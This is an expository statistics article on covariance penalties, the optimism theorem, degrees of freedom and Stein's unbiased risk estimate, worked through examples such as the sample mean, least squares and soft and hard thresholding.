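# Covariance penalties and Stein's unbiased risk estimate: estimating forecast risk from in-sample fit

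## In-sample fit, out-of-sample risk and the gap between them

Statisticians add a covariance penalty to a model's error on the data used to estimate it, so that the total estimates the model's error on new data. Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), named after the statistician Charles Stein, is a way to compute that penalty when the noise in the data is normally distributed. Forecasters need this correction because a model nearly always fits its estimation data better than it predicts later data, and they have only the error on the estimation data when they make a forecast.

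In-sample error tends to be too low because the same data are used to fit the model and to check it. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, illustrated this with a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal attempts. He fitted a logistic regression, a model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with two coefficients and the distance of the kick as the only predictor. It misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks, and Efron estimated that this 31% was too low by only 1.2 percentage points. He then fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, picked at random, which left 10 observations per coefficient instead of 50. It misclassified 8 of them, or 40%, and the estimated understatement rose to 6.6 points.

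### Setting and notation

The expectation of a random quantity, written E, is its average over endless repetitions of the data. The variance of the quantity is its expected squared distance from that expectation. The covariance of two quantities is the expected product of their deviations from their expectations, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. The bias of an estimate is its expectation minus the quantity it estimates, and an unbiased estimate has a bias of zero.

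There are n observations, and each one is a mean plus noise:

yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

The means μᵢ are fixed and unknown. The noise terms εᵢ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and common variance σ². A method (a regression, a moving average or any other rule) turns the observations into fitted values μ̂ᵢ. For new data, let y*ᵢ = μᵢ + ε*ᵢ be a second outcome with the same mean and fresh noise, independent of the first sample.

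| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Training error, or in-sample error | (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² |
| Prediction error | E[(1/n) Σ (y*ᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²] |
| Risk | E[(1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²] |
| Optimism | prediction error − E[training error] |

Only the training error can be computed from the data. The other three have to be estimated because they depend on outcomes not yet seen or on means that are never observed.

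Prediction error and risk differ by a constant. Split the error on a new outcome into two parts, y*ᵢ − μ̂ᵢ = (μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ) + ε*ᵢ, and square it. The first part squared averages out to the risk. The second part squared has expectation σ². The cross term, 2ε*ᵢ(μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ), has expectation zero, because the fresh noise has mean zero and is independent of everything that went into μ̂ᵢ. Hence

prediction error = risk + σ².

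The noise variance is thus a floor that no method can get under, and since it is the same floor for all of them, ranking methods by risk or by prediction error gives the same order. This is why the literature can be relaxed about the two words. Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism*, apply the name SURE to an estimate of prediction error, concede that this is a slight abuse, and point out that the two notions are equivalent anyway. (They work with sums where the table has averages, so their constant is nσ².)

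Expanding the training error in the same way leaves a cross term, which accounts for all of the optimism. The term remains because yᵢ helped to determine μ̂ᵢ, so the noise in yᵢ is not independent of the fitted value.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, recall the standard result that risk equals the average squared bias of the fitted values plus their average variance. A model with too few coefficients has high bias because it misses the shape of the means, and one with too many has high variance because it follows the noise. Training error reflects only the benefit of extra coefficients. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the squared residuals, so adding a predictor can never raise the training error, even if the predictor is made of random numbers. A forecaster who chose models by training error alone would therefore always choose the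 largest.

### The smallest case: a sample mean

Suppose all n observations share one mean μ, and the method fits their average ȳ to every one of them. The variance of ȳ is σ²/n. A new outcome y* is independent of ȳ, so the variances add, and the expected squared error is

σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n).

An old observation yᵢ is itself part of the average, with weight 1/n, which gives it a covariance of σ²/n with ȳ. The variance of a difference subtracts twice the covariance, so the expected training error is

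σ² + σ²/n − 2σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

The optimism is the difference between these, 2σ²/n.

Take n = 10 and σ² = 4. The expected training error is 3.6 and the expected prediction error is 4.4, so the optimism is 0.8. The risk is the expected prediction error minus σ², or 0.4. At n = 100, the expected training and prediction errors would be 3.96 and 4.04, a difference of 0.08 that most people would ignore.

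The optimism is twice the risk here because using ȳ in place of μ changes the average squared error on old and new observations by the same amount, (ȳ − μ)², but in opposite directions. If the forecaster knew μ and used it, the squared errors would average 4 on both. New outcomes scatter around μ, so forecasting ȳ instead adds (ȳ − μ)², or 0.4 on average, to their expected squared error. The ten old observations scatter around ȳ, the number that minimises their squared distances, so their average squared error falls by exactly (ȳ − μ)². Dividing the sum of squares by n − 1 rather than n, as textbooks do, corrects only the second effect. It raises the expected value from 3.6 to 4, which gives an unbiased estimate of the noise variance but is still 0.4 below the prediction error.

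This toy case is also a real forecasting method. *Introduction to Forecasting*, an online textbook chapter, lists it as the mean method, which forecasts every future value as the average of the series so far. If the series is a constant plus uncorrelated noise, the expected squared error is 4.4 whether the forecast is for next month or next year.

For least squares with p coefficients and fixed predictors, Rosset and Tibshirani give the optimism as 2σ²p/n, and the sample mean is the case p = 1. An example in *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) compares this average with the gap in a single data set. A fourth-degree polynomial (five coefficients) was fitted by least squares to 20 points simulated around a smooth curve with noise variance 2. The training error was 1.99. The average squared distance between the fitted values and the true curve, which is known because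 the data are simulated, was 0.40. The expected error of this fit on new outcomes at the same 20 points is therefore 2 + 0.40 = 2.40, which is 21% more than the training error. The gap was 0.41, whereas the formula gives 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1.00.

Optimism is an average over repeated data sets, and the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error in any one data set can be far from it. Similarly, "unbiased" means that Stein's estimate is right on average, so it need not follow the gap from sample to sample. In a simulation of 100 small data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, Efron found that his estimate of the optimism was nearly unbiased for the expected value, but its correlation with the actual gap in each data set was −0.84. The estimate tended to be smaller when the gap was larger, which made it a poor guide to how much the in-sample error understated the out-of-sample error for a particular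 data set.

### Holding data out or correcting the fit

One way to account for the gap is to hold out some observations from fitting and measure the error on them. The other is to fit the model to all the data and add an estimate of the optimism to the training error.

Holding data out requires very little theory. The oldest version splits the sample at random into two halves, one for fitting and one for testing. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* points out that the test half gives a valid error estimate even if the analyst cheated on the fitting half, say by throwing out inconvenient points. The drawback is the loss of data, as the ten observations above show. Suppose the noise is normal, with σ² = 4 as before. If we fit the mean to five values and test it on the other five, the expected test error is 4(1 + 1/5) = 4.8, which is correct for a mean of five values but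 too high for the mean of ten that the forecaster will actually use. The test error is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 3.2. We can instead correct the in-sample figure by estimating σ² from all ten values with the n − 1 divisor and adding 2/10 of that estimate to the training error. The result has the correct expectation, 4.4, and a standard deviation of about 2.1.

The correction gets this advantage by assuming that the noise terms are uncorrelated and share one variance, and that the analyst has a decent estimate of that variance. Under those conditions, every observation can be used both to fit the model and to assess it. If the noise is correlated from one period to the next, as it often is in economic series, 2σ²/n is the wrong amount to add.

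A forecaster with several thousand observations can set some aside for testing, and may well prefer to. This is harder with a short series. A company that withholds the last three of its ten annual sales figures loses close to a third of its information, including the most recent. *Forecasting very short time series*, a section of a forecasting textbook, also notes that such series leave too little data to withhold for testing. It recommends AICc, a criterion that penalizes a model for each parameter it estimates, as a proxy for the out-of-sample squared error one step ahead. R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* adds that there is no justification for the popular minimum of 30 observations for ARIMA models, a standard family of time series models. The optimism formula supports this criticism, because optimism depends on the amount of noise and the number of coefficients relative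 to n, and a threshold on n alone ignores both the noise and the number of coefficients.

### Where the idea came from

The correction has more than one origin. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, traced his version to discussions with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963. The C in the name honours Daniel, and Mallows described the method publicly in 1964 and 1966. Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, proposed the final prediction error for deciding how many past values of a series an autoregressive model should use to predict it. With no past values in the model, his formula gives σ²(1 + 1/n), the same as for the sample mean. Mallows and Akaike both worked with linear models. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, found an unbiased estimate of risk for an arbitrary estimate of normal means, linear or not. Efron's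 1986 article extended the argument to yes-or-no data and other measures of error, and he coined the term "optimism", according to the University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*. Efron (2004), in *The Estimation of Prediction Error*, treated covariance penalties alongside cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. Tibshirani and Rosset credit him with more general versions of the basic theorem in that paper.

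### Old predictor values and new ones

So far, each new outcome y*ᵢ has had the same mean as the old yᵢ, which is a substantive assumption in a regression. Suppose an electricity company regresses daily demand on temperature, using 60 days of records. It could ask how well the fitted line would predict demand on 60 further days with exactly the same temperatures, which is called fixed-X prediction (X denotes the predictors). Or it could ask about days whose temperatures are new draws from the local climate, which is called random-X prediction. Some of those days will be hotter or colder than nearly all the recorded days, and the line is least reliable at such temperatures.

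In a small simulation, Efron fitted a straight line to each of 20 data sets of 20 points and compared two prediction errors. The error for a new pair of predictor and outcome was usually larger than the error for new outcomes at the original predictor values. For the sample mean, which uses no predictors, both errors equal σ²(1 + 1/n).

The fixed-X view assumes that the predictor values in the sample are not random and that prediction takes place at those same values. Rosset and Tibshirani separate these two assumptions and show that the first matters little. If the sample's predictors are random but prediction still takes place at the sampled values, the optimism of least squares is still 2σ²p/n. They regard the second assumption as critical, and as unrealistic in most prediction problems.

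Many writers use "in-sample prediction error" for the error on new outcomes at the old predictor values. That is a fixed-X prediction error, which includes the optimism. The in-sample error in the table above is the training error, which excludes it.

The founding papers differed on whether to treat the predictors as fixed or random. Mallows stated that his were "fixed design variables" and not a random sample from a population. Akaike defined FPE as the error of a fitted autoregression when applied to another, independent realization of the same process. The predictors in an autoregression are past values of the series, so a new realization brings new predictor values, and his target was closer to random-X. A forecaster's situation doesn't exactly match either one. The predictor values for next quarter are usually new, but in an autoregression they are also the last few observations of the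 sample used to estimate the coefficients.

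## Why the gap equals twice a covariance

For the sample mean, an old observation had a covariance of σ²/n with the fitted value, a new outcome had none, and the optimism came to 2σ²/n. By the same arithmetic, the optimism of any method under squared error equals twice the average covariance between an observation and its own fitted value. Statisticians call this the optimism theorem.

### The proof

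Take one observation yᵢ and measure both it and its fitted value from the true mean μᵢ. Since yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ) − (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ), the squared error on the old observation is

(yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² = (yᵢ − μᵢ)² + (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2(yᵢ − μᵢ)(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ).

The squared error on the new outcome has the same form:

(y*ᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² = (y*ᵢ − μᵢ)² + (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2(y*ᵢ − μᵢ)(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ).

Now take expectations and subtract the old line from the new one. The leading terms both have expectation σ², so they cancel. The middle terms are identical, so they cancel too. Only the products remain:

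E(y*ᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² − E(yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² = 2E[(yᵢ − μᵢ)(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)] − 2E[(y*ᵢ − μᵢ)(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)].

Both expectations on the right are covariances. Strictly, a covariance measures μ̂ᵢ from its own expectation, which differs from μᵢ if the method is biased. But that difference is a constant, and a constant times yᵢ − μᵢ has expectation zero. The right-hand side is therefore 2Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) − 2Cov(μ̂ᵢ, y*ᵢ). The last covariance is zero because the new outcome is independent of the data behind the fit. Averaging over all n observations gives

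optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ).

The University of Michigan's notes introduce the true mean only at the end of the derivation. First, the expected squares of yᵢ and y*ᵢ cancel, leaving 2E[(yᵢ − y*ᵢ)μ̂ᵢ]. This form of the optimism measures how much more closely the fitted values align with the old outcomes than with new ones.

### What the proof needs

The argument relies on squared error, because other losses do not expand in this way. It also requires each new outcome to have the same mean and variance as its old counterpart and to be uncorrelated with the fitted value. The variances can differ across observations. If a shop's December sales are noisier than its June sales, the theorem still holds as long as new December sales are as noisy as old ones. Tibshirani and Rosset also give a version for this case that divides each squared error and each covariance by that observation's variance.

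The proof also holds for non-normal noise and nonlinear methods. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, a 2014 paper, states the result for any fitting procedure when the errors are uncorrelated and share one variance. The model can also be wrong. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved trend, the bias is part of (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)², which appears in both errors and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

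The old observations may even be correlated. Efron remarked in 1986 that his proof for yes-or-no data uses only the mean of each new outcome given the old data, so it also holds for correlated observations. For the sample mean, the covariances add up to n times the variance of ȳ, and the optimism is twice that variance. Suppose ten observations have noise variance 4, and their correlation is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for observations two periods apart, and so on, halving with each further period. The variance of ȳ is then 1.04, compared with 0.4 for uncorrelated observations, and the optimism is 2.08 instead of 0.8.

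The figure of 2.08 applies to a second, independent run of the series. A forecaster usually wants to predict the continuation of the first run, whose noise is correlated with the sample. Cov(μ̂ᵢ, y*ᵢ) can then be nonzero, so it has to stay in the formula, as *Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* (2023) points out.

### Degrees of freedom

Dividing the covariances by the noise variance turns them into a pure number, the method's degrees of freedom:

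df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ), so that optimism = 2σ² df/n.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) describes degrees of freedom as the effective number of parameters a method uses. This number puts methods with unrelated settings on one scale. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) defines it as whatever value makes the optimism formula true. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) interprets it as the number of linearly independent predictors at which least squares would have the same optimism. If a method has six degrees of freedom, its in-sample error therefore understates its prediction error by as much as it would for a regression with six coefficients.

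Four simple methods show how the definition works.

A forecaster picks a number c before seeing any data and uses it to predict every observation. A constant has zero covariance with the observations, so the method has 0 degrees of freedom and its training error is an unbiased estimate of its prediction error.

**The sample mean.** The n covariances of σ²/n sum to σ², which gives 1 degree of freedom.

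**Least squares with p fixed predictors.** Let X be the table of predictor values, with n rows and p columns, none of them a combination of the others. The fitted values are Hy, where y is the column of observations and

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

This is the projection matrix, which turns the observations into the closest fit that the predictors allow. The fitted value μ̂ᵢ is a weighted sum of all the observations, in which yᵢ has the weight Hᵢᵢ. The noise terms are uncorrelated, so only yᵢ's own share of the sum contributes, and Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) = σ²Hᵢᵢ. The degrees of freedom are therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of H, known as its trace. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so

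tr(X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = tr(Iₚ) = p,

where Iₚ is the p × p matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A straight-line trend through five equally spaced periods has two coefficients, an intercept and a slope. The diagonal entries of H are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 2, the number of coefficients. A change in the last observation moves its own fitted value three times as much as an equal change in the middle observation would move the middle fitted value. Rosset and Tibshirani call the covariances "self-influence terms" because they reflect this effect of each observation on its own fitted value.

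One method repeats the data, setting μ̂ᵢ = yᵢ. Each covariance is then the variance σ², and there are n degrees of freedom. The training error is zero, while the prediction error is the expected squared difference between two independent outcomes with the same mean, which is 2σ². A retailer uses this method when it forecasts each month of next year with this year's figure for the same month.

The row for the sample mean assumes that all the true means are equal, and the row for least squares assumes that the regression model is correct. In the top row, b² is the average squared distance between c and the true means.

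| Method | Degrees of freedom | Expected training error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant c | 0 | σ² + b² | σ² + b² |
| Sample mean | 1 | σ²(1 − 1/n) | σ²(1 + 1/n) |
| Least squares, p predictors | p | σ²(1 − p/n) | σ²(1 + p/n) |
| Repeating the data | n | 0 | 2σ² |

A method with few degrees of freedom can still predict badly. If σ² = 4 and the constant is 3 units away from every mean, its training and prediction errors both average 13. Repeating the data has an average prediction error of 8, even though its training error is useless as a guide to prediction error. Averages of the k nearest observations fall between the sample mean and repetition. Each observation has a weight of 1/k in its own fitted value, so the method has n/k degrees of freedom (Carnegie Mellon University).

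The count for least squares is p only if the analyst fixed the predictors without looking at the outcomes. If the analyst searched through many predictors and kept the best few, the covariance has to be computed for the search and the regression together. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) makes this point about settings chosen using the outcomes. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* compares best subset selection, which tries every combination of predictors, with the lasso, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. When both keep the same number of predictors on average, the training error of best subset selection generally understates its forecast error by far more.

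### Why one sample does not reveal the covariance

The covariance is an average over repeated data sets, but the forecaster has only one, which gives a single pair, yᵢ and μ̂ᵢ, for each observation. If the forecaster knew μᵢ, the product (yᵢ − μᵢ)(μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ) would be an unbiased estimate of the covariance. But μᵢ is unknown, and replacing it with its estimate μ̂ᵢ always makes the product zero.

The covariances in the theorem differ from the ordinary sample covariance between the n observations and the n fitted values, which measures whether high fitted values go with high observations across the sample. Suppose a shop writes down twelve monthly forecasts before the year begins, and they rise and fall with the seasons as sales do. The sample covariance will be large, but every covariance in the theorem is zero because the forecasts would have been the same if the noise had turned out differently.

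*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* describes the covariances as "not observable statistics". For least squares with fixed predictors, statisticians can derive them algebraically, leaving only σ² unknown. For other methods, they estimate the covariances by simulating new data sets or, if the noise is normal, from the derivatives of the fitted values.

### Other measures of error

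Squared error does not suit every forecast. People who forecast yes-or-no outcomes often count their wrong calls instead. But as Fan and Zhang (2018) point out in *Assessing Prediction Error of Nonparametric Regression and Classification under Bregman Divergence*, this measure treats forecasts of 60% and 90% as equally good if the event happens. A loss based on the logarithm of the forecast probability distinguishes them.

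Efron extended the theorem to a class of losses that includes all of these. Each one starts from a concave function q, a curve that lies on or below all of its tangent lines. Draw the tangent at the prediction μ̂. The loss when the outcome is y is the height of that tangent above the curve at y:

Q(y, μ̂) = q(μ̂) + q′(μ̂)(y − μ̂) − q(y),

where q′ is the slope of q. Now define λ̂ᵢ = −q′(μ̂ᵢ)/2. The general formula is

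optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(λ̂ᵢ, yᵢ).

The proof again subtracts Q(yᵢ, μ̂ᵢ) from Q(y*ᵢ, μ̂ᵢ), which cancels the terms q(μ̂ᵢ). The terms q(yᵢ) and q(y*ᵢ) have the same expectation if the old and new outcomes have the same distribution. The expected difference is therefore the expectation of q′(μ̂ᵢ)(y*ᵢ − yᵢ), which equals −Cov(q′(μ̂ᵢ), yᵢ), or 2Cov(λ̂ᵢ, yᵢ).

For outcomes coded 0 and 1, with μ̂ as the forecast probability of a 1, the main choices are these:

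| Loss | q(m) | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | m(1 − m) | μ̂ − ½ |
| Classification error | the smaller of m and 1 − m | ½ if μ̂ is above ½, otherwise −½ |
| Deviance | −2[m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m)] | log(μ̂/(1 − μ̂)) |

Deviance is minus twice the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Subtracting ½ doesn't change a covariance, so the row for squared error reproduces the original theorem.

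A share price rises or falls with equal probability on each of three independent days. A forecaster looks at the three days and predicts the majority direction for every day. With probability 1/4, all three days agree and the prediction is right on all three. Otherwise it is wrong on one day in three. The expected training error is therefore (3/4)(1/3) = 1/4, while the error rate on new days is 1/2.

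The formula gives the same gap. For classification error, the covariance is the variance of yᵢ, here 1/4, times the amount by which a rise on day i increases the probability of an "up" call. If the price rose on day i, the call is "up" when the price also rose on at least one of the other two days, which has probability 3/4. If it fell on day i, the call is "up" only when it rose on both other days, which has probability 1/4. The covariance is therefore (1/4)(3/4 − 1/4) = 1/8, and twice the average covariance is 1/4.

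If an analyst fits a correct model of a standard type, such as logistic regression, by maximum likelihood, the optimism in deviance is about 2p/n (Holbrook, Lumley and Gillen, 2017, *Estimating prediction error for complex samples*). Akaike's information criterion (AIC) rests on this approximation, which can be rough. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* tests it with 100 simulated sets of outcomes for 200 transplant patients and a logistic regression with 17 coefficients. The sum of the covariances, estimated by simulation, averaged 23.08 with a standard error of 0.40, so a penalty based on 17 would have been about a quarter too small.

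Efron's class of losses excludes absolute error, which forecasters often use. The true mean minimises the expected value of every loss in the class, whereas the median minimises expected absolute error.

### The sign of the penalty

The theorem allows a covariance of either sign, so training error is not always too low, despite the name "optimism". Zhang, in *Comment*, a 2004 discussion of Efron's work, gave a condition that determines the sign. If μ̂ᵢ never falls when yᵢ rises and the other observations are held fixed, its covariance with yᵢ is zero or positive, because two quantities that move in the same direction cannot have a negative covariance. Averaging over the other observations preserves the sign. The result also holds for Efron's other losses, because q is concave and λ̂ᵢ therefore never falls when μ̂ᵢ rises. If μ̂ᵢ never rises when yᵢ does, the covariance is zero or negative,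 and the training error tends to be too high.

Most sensible methods meet the condition for a non-negative penalty, but it is easy to construct one that does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that good months are followed by equally bad ones, and so predicts 2ȳ − yᵢ, which is as far below the average as yᵢ was above it. If the months share one mean and have uncorrelated noise, this method has 2 − n degrees of freedom. With n = 10 and σ² = 4, the expected training error is 14.4 and the prediction error is 8. The method therefore has an optimism of −6.4, meaning that its error is lower on new data than on the training data.

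Zhang's condition can be hard to check for a method that searches among models, because a small change in yᵢ may make it choose a different model. A separate argument covers methods that minimise squared training error over a fixed set of candidate fits. Suppose the analyst applies such a method to the old sample and to an independent new sample with the same distribution. This gives an old fit and a new fit. On the old sample, the old fit's error is no larger than the new fit's. By symmetry, the new fit's expected error on the old sample equals the old fit's expected error on the new sample, which is the prediction error. The expected training error therefore cannot exceed the prediction error, however abruptly the chosen model changes.

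## Stein's lemma and the unbiased risk estimate

If the noise is normal, Stein's lemma replaces each covariance in the optimism theorem with an average slope, the rate at which a fitted value changes when its own observation changes. The forecaster can compute these slopes from a single sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty.

### The lemma and its proof

Let Z be a standard normal variable, with mean zero, variance one and density φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). Let f be a smooth function with slope f′. The lemma is

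E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)].

The proof uses one property of the normal curve, φ′(z) = −zφ(z). Write the right-hand side as an integral over all z and integrate by parts:

E[f′(Z)] = ∫ f′(z)φ(z) dz = [f(z)φ(z)] − ∫ f(z)φ′(z) dz.

The bracket is the value of fφ at plus infinity minus its value at minus infinity. It is zero unless f grows fast enough to offset the rapid decay of φ in the tails. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same proof and rules this out by requiring "suitable decay". In the last integral, −φ′(z) = zφ(z), which leaves ∫ z f(z)φ(z) dz = E[Z f(Z)]. As a check, take f(z) = z³. The left side of the lemma is then E[Z⁴] = 3, and the right side is 3E[Z²] = 3.

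An observation y with mean μ and variance σ² can be written as μ + σZ. Apply the lemma to f(z) = g(μ + σz), whose slope is σg′, and multiply both sides by σ:

Cov(y, g(y)) = E[(y − μ)g(y)] = σ²E[g′(y)].

If g is a straight line with slope b, the covariance is bσ² for any noise distribution. If the noise is normal, the same rule holds for curves, with the average slope in place of b.

A fitted value μ̂ᵢ depends on all n observations. Hold every observation fixed except yᵢ. If the noise terms are independent, yᵢ is still normal with mean μᵢ and variance σ², so the one-dimensional lemma applies to μ̂ᵢ as a function of yᵢ alone. Averaging over the other observations then gives

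Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) = σ²E[∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yᵢ],

where ∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yᵢ is the slope of the fitted value in its own observation. The sum of these n slopes is the divergence of the fit, D. Its expectation equals the method's degrees of freedom. For least squares the slopes are the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, so D equals p in every sample. For a nonlinear method D varies from sample to sample.

### The two versions of SURE

Putting D into the optimism theorem gives an estimate of prediction error, and subtracting the noise variance turns it into an estimate of risk:

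SURE for prediction error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² + 2σ²D/n

SURE for risk = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² + 2σ²D/n − σ².

*Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques* (Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani, 2021) uses sums instead of averages. On that scale the two versions, neither of which contains a true mean, differ by nσ².

Their statement of Stein's theorem requires independent normal noise with a known common variance. The fit must be weakly differentiable in the data, which allows kinks but not jumps, and the squared fitted values and the slopes must have finite expectations.

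### Soft thresholding, step by step

A retailer compares the sales growth of ten stores with plan. Each observation is a store's departure from plan in percentage points, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The retailer suspects that most stores are really on plan. Soft thresholding suits this situation. It sets every observation within a distance t of zero to zero, and moves the others towards zero by t:

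μ̂ᵢ = sign(yᵢ) × max(|yᵢ| − t, 0).

The slope of μ̂ᵢ is 1 if the observation is above t or below −t, and 0 if it is between them. The slope is undefined at the kinks, t and −t, but an observation lands exactly on one of them with probability zero. D is therefore the number of observations above t or below −t. The calculation below uses t = 1.

| Store | Observation | Fitted value | Squared residual | Slope |
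|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.2 | −1.2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 5.40 | 3 |

The training error is 0.54 and the penalty is 2 × 1 × 3/10 = 0.60. SURE therefore estimates the prediction error as 1.14 and the risk as 0.14.

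At one extreme, t = 0, the method repeats the data, so the training error is 0, D is 10 and the estimated risk is 2 − 1 = 1. At the other, t = 4, it forecasts zero for every store, so the training error is 1.91, D is 0 and the estimated risk is 1.91 − 1 = 0.91.

### Hard thresholding and the cost of a jump

Hard thresholding also sets small observations to zero, but it leaves the survivors unchanged. Counting survivors does not work here, even though the slopes are the same as before, 1 for survivors and 0 for the rest.

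The count is wrong because the fit jumps at the threshold. In a weakly differentiable fit, the change in a fitted value between two points equals the integral of its slope between them. With a hard threshold at 2, raising an observation from 1.9 to 2.1 raises its fitted value from 0 to 2.1, but the slope integrates to only 0.1.

Suppose that every true mean is zero and the noise is standard normal. An observation then survives with probability 0.0455, so the count gives about 0.046 degrees of freedom per observation. The definition gives a different answer. The fitted value is y itself for survivors and zero otherwise, so its covariance with y is the expectation of y² restricted to |y| ≥ 2, which is

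4φ(2) + P(|Z| ≥ 2) = 4 × 0.0540 + 0.0455 = 0.2615.

*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* extends Stein's lemma to functions with jumps, which accounts for the missing 0.216. Integrating by parts separately on each side of a jump leaves a boundary term equal to the height of the jump times the normal density at that point. Hard thresholding at 2 jumps up by 2 at both −2 and 2, and each jump contributes 2φ(2) = 0.108.

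The expected training error is 1 − 0.2615 = 0.7385. If the forecaster uses the number of survivors as the degrees of freedom, SURE for risk averages 0.7385 + 0.0910 − 1 = −0.17, although risk cannot be negative. With the correct degrees of freedom, it averages 0.26.

The jump term is largest for true means close to the threshold. An observation whose true mean is 2 uses about 1.30 degrees of freedom, of which 0.50 is its chance of being kept and 0.80 comes from the jump. Using the observation itself as the estimate, without thresholding, would use only 1 degree of freedom.

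The forecaster cannot add the jump term to the count directly, because it depends on the unknown true means. In *Stein COnsistent Risk Estimator (SCORE) for hard thresholding*, Deledalle, Peyré and Fadili estimate the term from observations near the threshold, using a narrower range around it as the sample grows. Their estimate is biased, but its error per observation tends to zero. In a simulation with 200,000 observations, the threshold with the lowest estimated risk was close to the one with the lowest true risk. Another option is to remove the jump, as *Smooth Hard-Thresholding for Singular Values with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate* (2026) does for singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in a table of data.

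The method of Oliveira and colleagues requires no smoothness, but it estimates a slightly different risk. They add artificial normal noise to the data to make one copy for fitting, and subtract a rescaled version of the same noise to make a second copy for testing. With the right scaling the two copies are independent, so the test error is valid for any method, including regression trees, which SURE cannot handle. It estimates the risk for noisier data with variance (1 + α)σ², where the analyst chooses α. A small α keeps the problem close to the original but requires more repetitions for a stable estimate.

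A fit without jumps can still violate the condition on expectations. In *Generalized SURE for Exponential Families*, Eldar (2008) considers a rule that shrinks each observation separately, μ̂ᵢ = yᵢ − σ²/yᵢ. The estimate is sensible for large observations but diverges near zero. Its slope, 1 + σ²/yᵢ², has an infinite expectation because a normal observation falls near zero too often. SURE can still be computed for each sample, but it has no finite expectation. The problem disappears if the rule divides by the sum of at least three squared observations, as James–Stein shrinkage does.

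### Correlated noise

Eldar extended SURE to normal noise with a known covariance matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise in observations i and j. A change in yᵢ now tends to come with changes in its neighbours, which also affect μ̂ᵢ. The lemma therefore has to include the slope of μ̂ᵢ in every observation:

Cov(μ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ E[∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yⱼ].

The penalty becomes 2/n times the sum of Cᵢⱼ ∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yⱼ over all pairs i and j. To get from prediction error to risk, the forecaster subtracts the average of the n variances on the diagonal of C.

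In the earlier example, the ten correlated observations have variance 4 and correlations that halve with each period. Every slope of the sample mean is 1/10, and the entries of C add up to 104. The penalty is therefore (2/10) × (1/10) × 104 = 2.08, which agrees with the direct calculation. Using only the own slopes would give 0.8. The matrix for ten observations has 55 distinct entries, and a forecaster with one short series can hardly know them without assuming a simple pattern.

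### Noise that is not normal

The lemma holds for all suitable functions only if the noise is normal. For other noise, *Relaxing the Gaussian assumption in Shrinkage and SURE in high dimension* (Fathi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses an identity that still expresses the covariance as σ² times an average slope, but the average is over a different distribution from that of the observation. SURE therefore averages a nonlinear method's slopes over the wrong distribution when the noise is not normal. The difference doesn't matter for a linear method, because its slopes are the same everywhere.

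Non-normal noise can badly bias SURE for thresholding. Suppose all the true means are zero and the noise has variance 1 and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. Soft thresholding at 2 leaves an observation nonzero with probability 0.059, but the true degrees of freedom are 0.143 per observation. Counting the nonzero estimates therefore makes the penalty less than half as large as it should be. But Fathi and colleagues show that in problems with many means, the bias is small enough in many non-normal cases for an analyst to use the ordinary formula to choose good settings for a method.

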